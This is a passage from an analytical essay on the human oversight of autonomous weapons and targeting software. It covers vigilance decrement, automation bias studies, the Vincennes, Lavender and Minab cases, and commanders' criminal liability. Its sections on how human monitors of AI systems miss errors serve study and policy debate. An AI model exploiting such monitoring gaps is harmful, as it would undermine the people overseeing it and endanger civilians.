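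Heller's own position requires somebody to make a judgment of this sort. He thinks a state may use an autonomous weapon in a particular combat situation only if the weapon can comply with the law there at least as well as human soldiers, and that the state bears the burden of showing this. He expects weapons to meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in dense cities. If he is right, a commander who relies on the weapon's superiority has to know which situation she is in, and whether it has changed since she launched the weapon.

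Oversight also includes work done before the final decision to fire. CNA (2018), an American defence research organisation, concluded that having a human in the loop for that decision would not eliminate the risk to civilians. In one of its cases, a helicopter crew who thought they were preventing an expected attack took aim at a convoy carrying women and children. Moving critical tasks to an earlier stage of targeting worked better, because people then had fewer decisions to make under pressure. The international force in Afghanistan began changing its procedures in this way in 2009. This supports removing some people from the final decision to fire and giving them tasks earlier in the targeting process.

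### Trusted subordinates

Commanders watch some people more closely than others. A captain leaves an experienced officer alone on the bridge but checks on a new one every half hour. Denying a machine the same trust can look like prejudice if its record is better than the experienced officer's.

In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) argues that the Pentagon should treat AI agents as subordinates who earn trust through observed performance, including when they are out of contact. He runs dozens of agents as a hobby and gives them intent and limits, as the military taught him to do with people. But he does not think agents become answerable, as a person does when a superior puts them in a position, and he holds that the commander has to own all the risk. This fits the older rule that commanders keep responsibility when they delegate authority, except that an agent cannot take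 on responsibility of its own.

His evidence on performance points to another difference. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview tasks of very different lengths. In all six attempts, the model solved a robotics task that would take a human expert 30 hours, but it failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. The comparison is indirect because these were computer tasks, not weapons tests, but it shows why a machine is harder to trust. An officer who has navigated through a storm at night can almost certainly read a chart in daylight. A machine's success at something hard is weaker evidence that it can do something easy, so the commander needs to have seen it do the particular job.

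A human subordinate also has a conscience and legal duties of his own. A lieutenant whose captain supervises him less closely must still cancel an attack if he sees that the target is a school bus, but if the captain relaxes her supervision of LOCAAS, there may be nobody left who would notice the bus.

The objection is still right that trust should affect how closely a commander watches. She would be foolish to treat a weapon with years of checked results like a prototype. But she should not rely on any person or machine, however trusted, for an answer that source cannot provide.

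Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes how that can happen without any machine making the decision. In August 2009 he was with his US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers, looking through powerful scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He trusted his men and authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

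Ramos concludes that a human should keep the lethal decision in ground combat, where soldiers have to infer intentions from confusing scenes, though he accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. His own case fits that conclusion poorly, because a human made the decision with good information and elite troops and still got it wrong. Ramos acknowledges that an AI system that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

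The case is better evidence about trust. Each of Ramos's sources was reliable in the ordinary sense, and they agreed. But by his account all three reports were about the enemy, and men who have just heard that the enemy is closing in are likely to interpret movement as the enemy's. The agreement may have added less than it seemed to, as with the matching Patriot tracks before the F/A-18 was lost. A different kind of check, such as asking where every nearby American was, might have been more useful than another sighting. It may also have been impractical after 20 hours of fighting, and it would be unfair to judge him careless from a distance.

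### Oversight that changes nothing

The law requires feasible precautions, and a useless measure probably does not count as one. If an operator can see where LOCAAS is but cannot stop it, watching it protects nobody. The commander therefore has no duty to assign someone to watch it, and she should give that operator another job.

Live monitoring may still prevent harm, however, even if it has never done so before, just as a lifeguard at a quiet pool may go ten years without a rescue and still be needed. The commander should compare how much harm the operator could be expected to prevent by monitoring with how much the operator could prevent by doing something else. Suppose that live monitoring would prevent one wrong strike in 1,000 missions, while the same hours spent checking search boxes before launch would prevent three. The commander should move the operator to the search boxes. This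 ends live monitoring, but it is consistent with her duty because its purpose is to protect civilians better.

The record of reliability also depends on oversight. LOCAAS blows up when it attacks, so the claim that it has never hit a wrong target is good evidence only if people have examined what it hit. If nobody examines a weapon's strikes, it will have no known errors, however many it makes. If the commander stops checking because the record is clean, the record will gradually stop being evidence that the weapon is reliable.

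She does not have to examine everything. If the weapon had deteriorated to the point where 5 per cent of its strikes were wrong, a random sample of 60 strikes would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them:

1 − (95/100)^60 ≈ 0.95

Commanders will often have to rely on drone or satellite images, since the sites may be behind enemy lines, and some mistakes will not be visible from above. But this kind of sampling takes less staff time than assigning an operator to every flight, and it gives the commander a reason to watch less, which she can renew each month.

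### The freedom to hold fire

The discussion so far has treated oversight as a way to prevent mistakes, and on that view a machine that made none would need little oversight. In *Programmed to Obey* (2025), the Israeli law professors Shany and Shereshevsky offer a reason to keep a human in the decision that does not depend on mistakes. They assume that autonomous weapons could follow the law of armed conflict at least as well as soldiers do, but still object to using them unless a person can intervene in the targeting decision during the engagement.

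They start from the premise that the law permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them, so a soldier may always choose not to shoot. They take their main example from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, by way of the philosopher Michael Walzer. Orwell saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. He could lawfully have fired, but he didn't feel like shooting at someone who looked so much like a fellow creature.

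Other writers have used stories like this to argue that machines lack compassion. Shany and Shereshevsky recognize that this argument is weak because soldiers also feel hatred and fear. They base their own argument on the possibility that someone could decide not to fire, whether out of pity, principle or whim. As long as that is possible, the person targeted has some hope, and the person aiming is more than part of a mechanism. They argue that once an autonomous weapon is searching, the outcome is fixed.

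They also worry about scale. Armies have never attacked everything they lawfully could, and machines that attack every lawful target they find could make war far more destructive without any violation of the law. Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, similarly thinks we should ask whether current choices are leading to a more violent future, rather than whether they comply with the law.

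Heller had already replied to the related argument that only humans can choose not to kill. He thinks sparing people who may lawfully be killed has unintended consequences that are more likely to make war less humane, especially given the biases and ugly emotions that come with compassion. The man with the trousers, for example, may have gone back to fighting. *No Right To Mercy* (Zając, 2020) treats dignity arguments as claims that combatants have moral rights beyond those in existing law, and criticises them. It is hard to show that an enemy soldier has a right to the chance that someone will pity him.

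Letting an operator stop attacks but not add targets would, however, answer Heller's point about ugly emotions. The operator could show mercy, but he could not act on hatred by killing anyone the machine would have spared. He might still use the veto unfairly, saving only people who resemble him, but that seems a smaller evil. An operator with a veto would also satisfy Shany and Shereshevsky, since they count a human on the loop as having meaningful control.

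A more serious difficulty is that the choice need not come at the last moment. In *Keep the Human in the Loop*, Reed, a former soldier who fought for Ukraine, recalls asking his platoon commander in 2022 for permission to drop a grenade on a Russian observation post. The commander refused, saying that killing the men would bring revenge and that nobody needed to die. This is one man's recollection, but it describes the restraint that Shany and Shereshevsky value. The commander exercised it before anything took off, and someone deciding whether to launch LOCAAS is free to do the same.

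Shany and Shereshevsky could reply that a decision made at launch leaves no chance to reconsider when the man with the trousers appears. The same is true of a shell fired at a trench beyond the horizon. Orwell could spare the soldier only because he could see him. Their argument is therefore strongest against weapons that target individual people at close range, where an operator could see a face. It is much weaker against CAPTOR, or against LOCAAS when an operator would see only the outline of a vehicle.

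They also accept that other considerations could override their argument, particularly if machines far outperformed people and greatly reduced suffering. They think it would also weaken if engineers designed weapons to forgo some lawful attacks, but they see little sign that any state plans to do this. Because they care about the ability to choose, they object far less to software that recommends targets to a human, even if the human nearly always agrees. But an operator who approved every strike without reading the screen would still have the formal freedom they want to preserve, and he would not protect the driver of a crane truck that the software recommended as a target.

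So their argument gives a commander a reason to keep a person who can say no, at least where the weapon targets people, but how attentive that person should be has to depend on the risk to bystanders. She can also partly address their worry about scale without a data link. If the law would allow her to destroy all 40 launchers in a district, but destroying ten would protect the city, she can send ten weapons.

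## Whether commanders can oversee such machines in practice

A commander can order someone to watch LOCAAS, but the order doesn't ensure that the person will notice what matters. Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied people who monitor machines and found that they get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch, and that they tend to trust the machine's output.

### Attention and trust

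The Royal Air Force wanted to know why its wartime radar operators were missing contacts on anti-submarine patrols. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth sat volunteers in front of a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small, regular steps. Twelve times each half hour the pointer made a double step, and the volunteers had to press a key when they saw it. In results published in 1948, they missed about 15 per cent of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour.

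Psychologists now call this decline the vigilance decrement. Mackworth's volunteers had something to detect every two or three minutes. An operator whose weapon picks a wrong target once in 500 missions might go a whole tour without seeing it happen, so he would probably do worse than they did. In its April targeting doctrine, the Pentagon foresees AI initiating actions while humans monitor, which depends on this kind of watching.

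**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when an operator approves a strike on a crane truck because the screen labels it a launcher. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when a school bus is in plain view but the operator does nothing because he is waiting for a warning.

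Reliable automation seems to make these errors more common. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more of them when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Suppose a weapon picks 100 wrong targets in 10,000 engagements and its operators catch 70 of them, so 30 get through. Engineers then cut the errors to ten, but the operators have stopped expecting mistakes and catch only two, so eight get through. The improved weapon is still much safer than the old one, but a commander who assumed the operators were still catching 70 percent of errors would plan for only three to get through.

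### Experiments on people who get advice from AI

The largest study of automation bias in a military setting is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or the enemy. They had ten seconds to decide, or seven in the harder rounds.

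After answering, most participants received a recommendation and could change their answers. The researchers randomly varied whether it came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the source had been extensively tested or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. An officer who has had one briefing on a weapon may therefore be more likely to over-trust it than one who has had none.

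Horowitz and Kahn collected those answers from the general public in 2022. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or under and had been to university. The comparison covers the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the advice against the picture. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9 per cent, counting trials in which the advice was right. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, they estimated that cadets would follow it about 8 per cent of the time and civilians about 18 per cent.

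A second result is also encouraging, because the cadets' trust followed the evidence they had about reliability. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source had been through extensive testing (8.5 per cent against 4.6 per cent), while civilians in the comparison group made no such distinction. Whether the source was a human or an AI made little difference to the cadets.

Kahn and colleagues suspect that the academy's training explains the difference but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The civilians had scored only 52 per cent during practice, barely better than guessing between two answers, while the cadets had scored 77 per cent. Someone who has not mastered a task has little basis for overruling a machine. The analysis adjusts for the practice scores, but people who learned the task better may also have taken it more seriously.

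The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure is hard to interpret because the number of trials suggests that it may include every easy round with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was already right and kept the same answer after the AI agreed should not be counted as rejecting its advice.

The cadets were not under fire when they took the survey, which lasted a median of 12 minutes. The survey also could not test errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. Omission is probably the bigger worry for a commander with an autonomous weapon, since the weapon does not request approval and the operator has to decide unprompted that something is wrong.

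Evidence from outside the military suggests that automation bias depends heavily on the people and the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed experiments in which people worked with AI advice. Nine found automation bias and four did not. Many of the nine paid online workers to do tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Where bias did appear among experts doing their real jobs, it was much weaker.

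People can oversee a machine well when they know the job, care about the result and have a way of checking it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs push users to verify the output independently, and that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. In the crane truck case, this suggests that a second picture from another sensor would help the operator more than a written explanation of why the weapon classified the target as a launcher. But expertise and high stakes are not enough without time. The Patriot crews of 2003 had every reason to care about the result but had a minute or less to decide.

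### What happened on the Vincennes

In the best-known case of its kind, the crew of the USS Vincennes was wrong even though the machine was right. The case counts against the common argument that a human should stay in the loop to catch the machine's mistakes.

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civilian and military airport. About seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. In the last minutes, crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them and gathering speed. The captain, Will Rogers, believed he was facing an F-14 fighter, and he had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire.

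Navy investigators replayed the data from the ship's Aegis system and found that the aircraft was still climbing when the ship fired its missiles. They attributed the error to stress and "scenario fulfillment". Someone had reported early on that the aircraft might be an F-14, and the crew, already in a battle, interpreted later information to fit that report. The altitude display that Ding criticises made this misreading easier.

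Kahn and colleagues treat the case as an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgment. They write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. Their claim goes further than the Navy's account, in which the system supplied the altitude and transponder signals and the crew had to work out what they meant. The crew's error is better described as misreading accurate data than as rejecting the machine's advice.

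Robert Work thinks that more automation might have helped. This is plausible, but the automation could have taken two different forms. A system that compared the crew's reports with its own track, and sounded an alarm when someone reported that a climbing aircraft was descending, would have addressed the actual cause and left the decision to Rogers. A system that decided for itself whether to fire would have been only as good as its criteria for a threat. Fifteen years later, Patriot's criteria were so broad that a British jet returning to base met them.

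David Carlson, who commanded the frigate USS Sides nearby, later wrote that he had looked at the same aircraft and concluded that it was no threat, so the case does not show that human judgment was useless that day. The two captains had similar training and much the same air picture, but Carlson's ship was not in the middle of a gun battle, which probably explains a good deal of the difference in their judgments.

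### Lavender and the 20 seconds

Israel's Lavender and the Pentagon's Maven Smart System provide information to people and do not fire, so neither is an autonomous weapon. They are still relevant because a person formally approves every target, which many critics want for autonomous weapons too.

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and the army relied on it even though a sample check had found that it was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The army denied using an AI system that identifies militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing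 intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues think the claim that reviews lasted seconds was probably wrong, citing later reporting in The Washington Post. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. Outsiders cannot settle this without the army's records.

If the 20-second review was typical, one officer could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At half an hour per name, the work would have taken 18,500 hours. An army that wants the list finished in weeks but does not assign hundreds of people to it has in effect chosen the short review. If Kahn and colleagues are right instead, commanders chose the confidence threshold. Either way, the choice that most affected how many wrong names were approved came before any officer looked at a name.

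### The school in Minab

Two American Tomahawk missiles hit the elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. Airwars (2026), an organisation that tracks civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. Iranian officials first announced 168 deaths, but in April the county prosecutor lowered the official toll to 156.

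The Pentagon began a full investigation in March. US Central Command (Centcom), which had carried out the strike, received the findings in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. An official attributed the delay since then to the need to trace failures going back years. In October The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth intended to withhold the report until after the elections. The House and Senate defense bills would both force its release to Congress. No release was known by early December, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

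Most of what is known about the findings therefore comes from unnamed officials. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation. The school stood on land that had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a military site. By 2017, walls and separate entrances had divided the school from the base. One analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database.

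Then the administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Planners used Palantir's Maven to prepare target lists in minutes, work that had once taken hours. Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials did not know why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

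CNN's sources describe a different failure. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's target-development platform carried alerts that old records needed checking, and that commanders in a hurry set them aside. Two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. If both reports are right, some people were waiting for a warning from one system while others were dismissing warnings in another. The first group made a textbook error of omission, but the officers in the second trusted the machine too little or cared more about speed, which isn't automation bias.

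Nobody has shown that software chose the school on its own. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* says so too, and reports that Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, says people kept the final authority. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people. The narrower claim, that staff relied on AI too heavily and that this contributed to the strike, is credible but unconfirmed, because it comes from officials who know the investigation but whose accounts outsiders cannot check. It is also compatible with Palantir's denial, because software can work as its makers intended while its users trust it to do something else.

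Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones, Lyngaas reports. This may well be true of Minab, but it is little comfort, because an officer at the last step who saw a file labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility had nothing to suggest it was a school unless someone also showed him the alert. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September said more generally that human approval may not be enough for control.

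Outside investigators also trace the fault to failures before the launch. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence".

A review by the Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists might have caught the error. Such reviews had become routine, though not mandatory. But Hegseth had cut these teams by roughly 90 per cent, and Centcom's had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from the team looked at the site. The officials were unsure whether a review would have raised doubts about the school, and with so few staff it could hardly have been thorough. If checking one site takes half an hour, checking a thousand takes 500 hours, which is about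 four days for ten people working 12-hour shifts, and about six weeks for one.

Palantir has since built a function into Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some. Automation of this kind might have corrected the crew of the Vincennes. But it also gives staff a reason to expect warnings from Maven, so the next error of omission may occur when the function misses an inconsistency.

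### The argument from inability

Take a case in which oversight really is hopeless. One operator keeps watch over eight loitering weapons for six hours. Each flags a vehicle every two minutes and attacks it unless he objects. That gives him 15 seconds per vehicle and 1,440 decisions before he goes off duty. Nobody could do this well, and a commander might argue:

1. Nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do.
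2. Nobody can oversee these weapons properly in these conditions.
3. So there is no duty to oversee them.

The first premise is the principle that "ought implies can", which philosophers associate with Immanuel Kant. The law of armed conflict largely reflects it, since it requires only feasible precautions. The second premise is true of this operator but false as a general claim about people and AI, as the cadets and the experts who checked advice well show.

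One response is to accept the conclusion and excuse everyone involved. This seems right for the operator. If he misses the crane truck at decision 1,100, it would be unfair to treat him like someone who was playing a game on his phone. He did not choose the number of weapons or the length of his shift.

Inability to oversee the machine is a much less convincing excuse for the commander. A surgeon who arrives at the hospital drunk cannot operate with proper care, but that does not permit him to operate without it. He could have stopped drinking the night before, and he can still fulfil his duty to operate carefully or not at all by declining to operate.

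The commander must similarly either give the weapons the oversight they need or not use them in that way. The argument from inability does not remove this duty, because she can always comply by sending fewer weapons, or none. On this second response, the duty applies earlier, when she is deciding whether to deploy the weapons and has time to think and consult the research on attention.

Refusing to deploy an autonomous weapon may sometimes be worse than deploying it without effective oversight. When missiles are minutes from a crowded port, there may be no time for anyone to check anything, and leaving the automatic defences off could kill thousands. This is a good reason not to require live oversight in every case, but the commander still has to decide whether using the defences is justified when nobody is effectively watching them. It very likely is over an empty sea. She must not accept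 a risk on the ground that an operator will catch the errors when she knows or should know that he won't.

A commander's duty is harder to define when she controls neither the staffing nor the tempo. In the Minab case, the administration demanded speed and the defense secretary cut the civilian-harm teams. An officer at Centcom could not hire nine specialists in February. Soldiers must refuse clearly unlawful orders, but an order to work through a target list with too few people will seldom be clearly unlawful. The officer could still report that the checks were not being done, ask for another day, or put the recently verified targets first and hold back the ones with old files. Beyond that, the duty belongs to the people who set the pace and cut the staff.

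When a duty is moved back to earlier decisions, each person can pass it to someone else. The operator points to the commander, the commander to the general, and the general to a minister who says that he relied on his officers. Asking what each of them knew and could have changed helps establish who was responsible for what. The minister could not have spotted the playground in the satellite picture, but he could have kept the people whose job was to look for one.

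### What a commander can do beforehand

Much of this earlier duty is dull administrative work. For the eight weapons, she can begin with arithmetic. If a proper check takes 30 seconds and each weapon flags a vehicle every two minutes, one operator can handle at most four:

120 ÷ 30 = 4

In practice, an operator can handle fewer weapons than he could if their flags arrived evenly spaced. Mackworth's results suggest relieving him after about half an hour, so a six-hour watch needs several operators. A commander with only one operator can fly two weapons for a short time, or have the weapons hold fire until he answers.

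Training should cover the machine's mistakes as well as its controls, which the Patriot crews' training did not do. The cadets' results suggest that people adjust their trust sensibly when told how thoroughly a system has been tested, so operators also need that information in a form they can use.

A commander can measure whether her operators' oversight works. Airport security agencies insert false images of weapons into screeners' X-ray images, which keeps the screeners alert and shows how many threats they miss. A commander could do the same in simulated missions by planting mistakes, such as a crane truck wrongly identified as a target, at both the start and the end of a long shift. The simulation would not reproduce the fear of a real battle, so the results would probably be too optimistic. If her operators still stop only two planted mistakes in ten, she should assume that eight in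 ten will get through in a real attack, and refuse any use of the weapon that she could not justify on that assumption.

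## Criminal and other legal liability of commanders

Suppose the commander launches LOCAAS without looking at a map on her desk that shows a construction site inside the search box. The weapon attacks a crane truck on its way to the site and kills the driver. Reading the map would have taken a minute, so she has breached her duty to take feasible precautions. Most people would think she deserves blame, but she has probably not committed a war crime.

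Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) explain in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that war crimes are only the serious violations of the law of armed conflict that international law also makes criminal, and that neglecting precautions is not one of them. If a commander left a map unread, a prosecutor could offer that as evidence that she meant to hit civilians, but it is much stronger evidence that she was careless.

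### What a war crime requires

A prosecutor has to prove both conduct and a state of mind. The required conduct differs a little between treaties. Under Additional Protocol I, an unlawful attack is a war crime only if it kills or injures someone. Under the Rome Statute (1998), the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), deliberately directing an attack at civilians is a crime even if the attack misses. The crane driver died, so the case depends mainly on the commander's state of mind.

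| The commander's state of mind | Additional Protocol I ("wilfully") | Rome Statute ("intent and knowledge") |
|---|---|---|
| She wanted to hit civilian trucks and set the weapon to do it | Crime | Crime |
| She wanted only launchers, but was virtually certain the weapon would attack a civilian truck | Crime | Crime |
| She saw the site on the map, realised the weapon might well attack a truck, and took the risk without good reason | Probably a crime | Probably not, though lawyers disagree |
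| She never looked at the map | No crime | No crime |
| She checked everything she could, and the truck still surprised her | No crime | No crime |

Courts and scholars disagree about whether recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is enough for criminal liability. Under the Red Cross commentary on Additional Protocol I, "wilfully" includes recklessness but not ordinary negligence, and international tribunals have agreed. ICC judges have required more, namely near certainty that the harm will follow. Zamani, in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, reads the court's judgment against the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga as confirming that recklessness is not enough. Bo and colleagues think the question is still open, because the ICC statute's article on unlawful attacks uses the word "intentionally", which may have a different meaning there. Some national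 laws go further and punish certain war crimes committed through negligence.

A reliable weapon makes near certainty harder to prove. If LOCAAS attacks a wrong object on one launch in 500, no commander can be virtually certain that today's launch will go wrong. A general who authorises 3,000 launches can be virtually certain that at least one will:

1 − (499/500)^3000 ≈ 0.998

It would be strange to convict a commander just for being sure that an autonomous weapon will eventually hit the wrong target, since the commander of almost any long air campaign can be equally sure that some bomb will hit the wrong building. A court would probably ask what he knew about a particular attack. If he knew that an attack would cause clearly excessive civilian harm, he could be guilty of a different crime, launching a disproportionate attack.

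The table also shows that a commander can lower her risk of criminal liability by not finding things out. A commander who reads the map and takes the risk anyway may be reckless, while one who never reads it is only negligent. Bo and colleagues point out that automation bias makes this problem worse, because a person who trusts the machine too much may honestly not notice the danger.

Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excludes criminal liability if it removes the required mental element. The article does not require the mistake to be reasonable, so an honest but unreasonable mistake can be a defence. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) suggests asking whether officers who strike civilians on the advice of targeting software made a reasonable mistake of fact in relying on it. That may be the right question in some national courts,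 but it is stricter than the test in Article 32.

Suppose LOCAAS has a data link, and the commander recognises the truck as civilian in time to abort but does nothing. She has plainly breached her duty to cancel the attack. It is less clear whether she has committed a war crime, because lawyers disagree about whether failing to stop an unlawful attack counts as carrying one out. Additional Protocol I requires states to suppress grave breaches that result from a failure to act, but the negotiators of the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about failures to act.

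In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) imagines an autonomous weapon sinking a cruise ship or destroying a village when nobody has acted intentionally or recklessly. Crootof argues that nobody can be criminally liable in such a case, and that nobody should be. It seems wrong to put a commander who forgot to read a map in the same category as one who deliberately shelled a market.

Heller objects that human mistakes leave the same gap. If a gunner honestly mistakes a crane truck for a launcher, he has no criminal intent, and his officer may have none either. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to Heller, instead describes the gap as the difficulty of holding people criminally responsible when they have little or no control over the weapon. Heller seems right about honest mistakes. But some apparent mistakes are not honest, and investigators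 can ask the gunner what he saw. When LOCAAS selects the truck, there is one fewer person who might have had criminal intent.

### From Yamashita to the Rome Statute

Command responsibility seems to offer a way around these difficulties, because a commander can be punished on the basis of what she should have known. Its modern form goes back to the case of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines at the end of the Second World War. His troops killed large numbers of civilians, many of them in Manila. In 1945 an American military commission sentenced him to death for failing to control his troops, without finding that he had ordered the killings. His lawyers argued that the American advance had wrecked his communications. The US Supreme Court let the sentence stand over two dissents, and the US Army hanged him in February 1946.

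Later treaties and tribunals defined the offence more carefully. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable if:

- she had effective command and control, or effective authority and control, over the forces concerned
- those forces committed crimes within the court's jurisdiction
- she knew, or owing to the circumstances should have known, that they were committing or about to commit them
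- she failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them for investigation and prosecution
- the crimes resulted from her failure to exercise control properly

The words "should have known" could cover a commander who never looked at the map. But she is liable only for crimes committed by her forces, and nobody under her command did anything wrong, so a prosecutor would have to argue that LOCAAS was one of her subordinates.

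### Can a weapon be a subordinate?

Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, argue that a weapon can be a subordinate. They write about software such as Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant was not connected to the internet, so the people who released the worm could not communicate with it once it was inside, just as an operator cannot communicate with a LOCAAS munition that has no data link.

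Buchan and Tsagourias argue that soldiers, like autonomous weapons, make their own decisions within a system of orders and supervision. A commander controls soldiers through personal and institutional authority and a weapon by technical means, but she can direct, restrict and withdraw both. ICC trial judges listed ten signs of effective control, such as the power to issue orders and to pull forces out of an area. Buchan and Tsagourias find that most apply to autonomous weapons.

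Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, replies that commanders can redirect or withdraw any weapon, yet nobody calls other weapons subordinates. Some of the ten signs, such as the power to promote and discipline people, make no sense for a machine. Because a commander also cannot punish LOCAAS or hand it over to a prosecutor, Spadaro concludes that the commander lacks the kind of control the doctrine requires.

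Command responsibility may not require the ability to punish. The judges defined effective control as the material ability to prevent or repress crimes *or* refer them to the authorities, so the ability to prevent them might be enough. They also defined "repress" to include restraining and holding back. Buchan and Tsagourias think a commander can restrain a weapon by correcting its software or taking it out of service.

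Even on their view, the LOCAAS without a data link is a difficult case. They accept that a commander's control is questionable when she cannot communicate with the weapon, and would decide the question on the evidence. This could reward a commander for choosing the version she cannot stop. They partly answer this worry by saying that a reasonable commander would not use a weapon that she cannot control, cannot reliably predict or has not tested.

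The requirement of a crime is harder to meet. Buchan and Tsagourias offer two ways to do so. One is to treat the weapon as having knowledge, because it senses its surroundings and its code specifies what an attack will do. That would not help a prosecutor here, because LOCAAS classified the truck as a launcher. If it "knew" anything, it knew that it was attacking a military target. A soldier who made the same mistake would have committed no crime, so his commander would not be liable under this doctrine.

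They prefer to require only a wrongful act, whatever the state of mind behind it. They compare the weapon to a soldier with a mental impairment who kills civilians. The impairment excuses the soldier, but not a commander who could have prevented the killing. Spadaro answers that such excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine can never form criminal intent. She thinks a subordinate must have committed a complete crime, including its mental element.

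Spadaro's argument is stronger under current law. If a wrongful act were enough to make a commander criminally liable, commanders could also become liable for their soldiers' honest mistakes, which would be a large change to the law for all commanders. Equally careless commanders would also be treated differently depending on their weapons, which would be odd. A commander who carelessly shells a crane truck with a howitzer commits no war crime, but one who is just as careless with LOCAAS could be convicted because her weapon would count as a subordinate.

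Some lawyers still want courts to adapt the doctrine of command responsibility. Scharf and Bazzy would treat targeting software as a "digital subordinate" that commanders must train and monitor, though any discipline would fall on people. They would also count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders. That usefully draws attention to people far from the battlefield, but a programmer who has never heard of an operation has little in common with Yamashita, who commanded the troops who committed the crimes. The subject remains unsettled. The Lieber Institute post *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that command responsibility fails when applied to autonomous weapons, but later presents it as a key way to hold commanders accountable for them.

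### What the commander should have known

Even if a court treated LOCAAS as a subordinate, the prosecutor would have to show what the commander knew or should have known before the strike.

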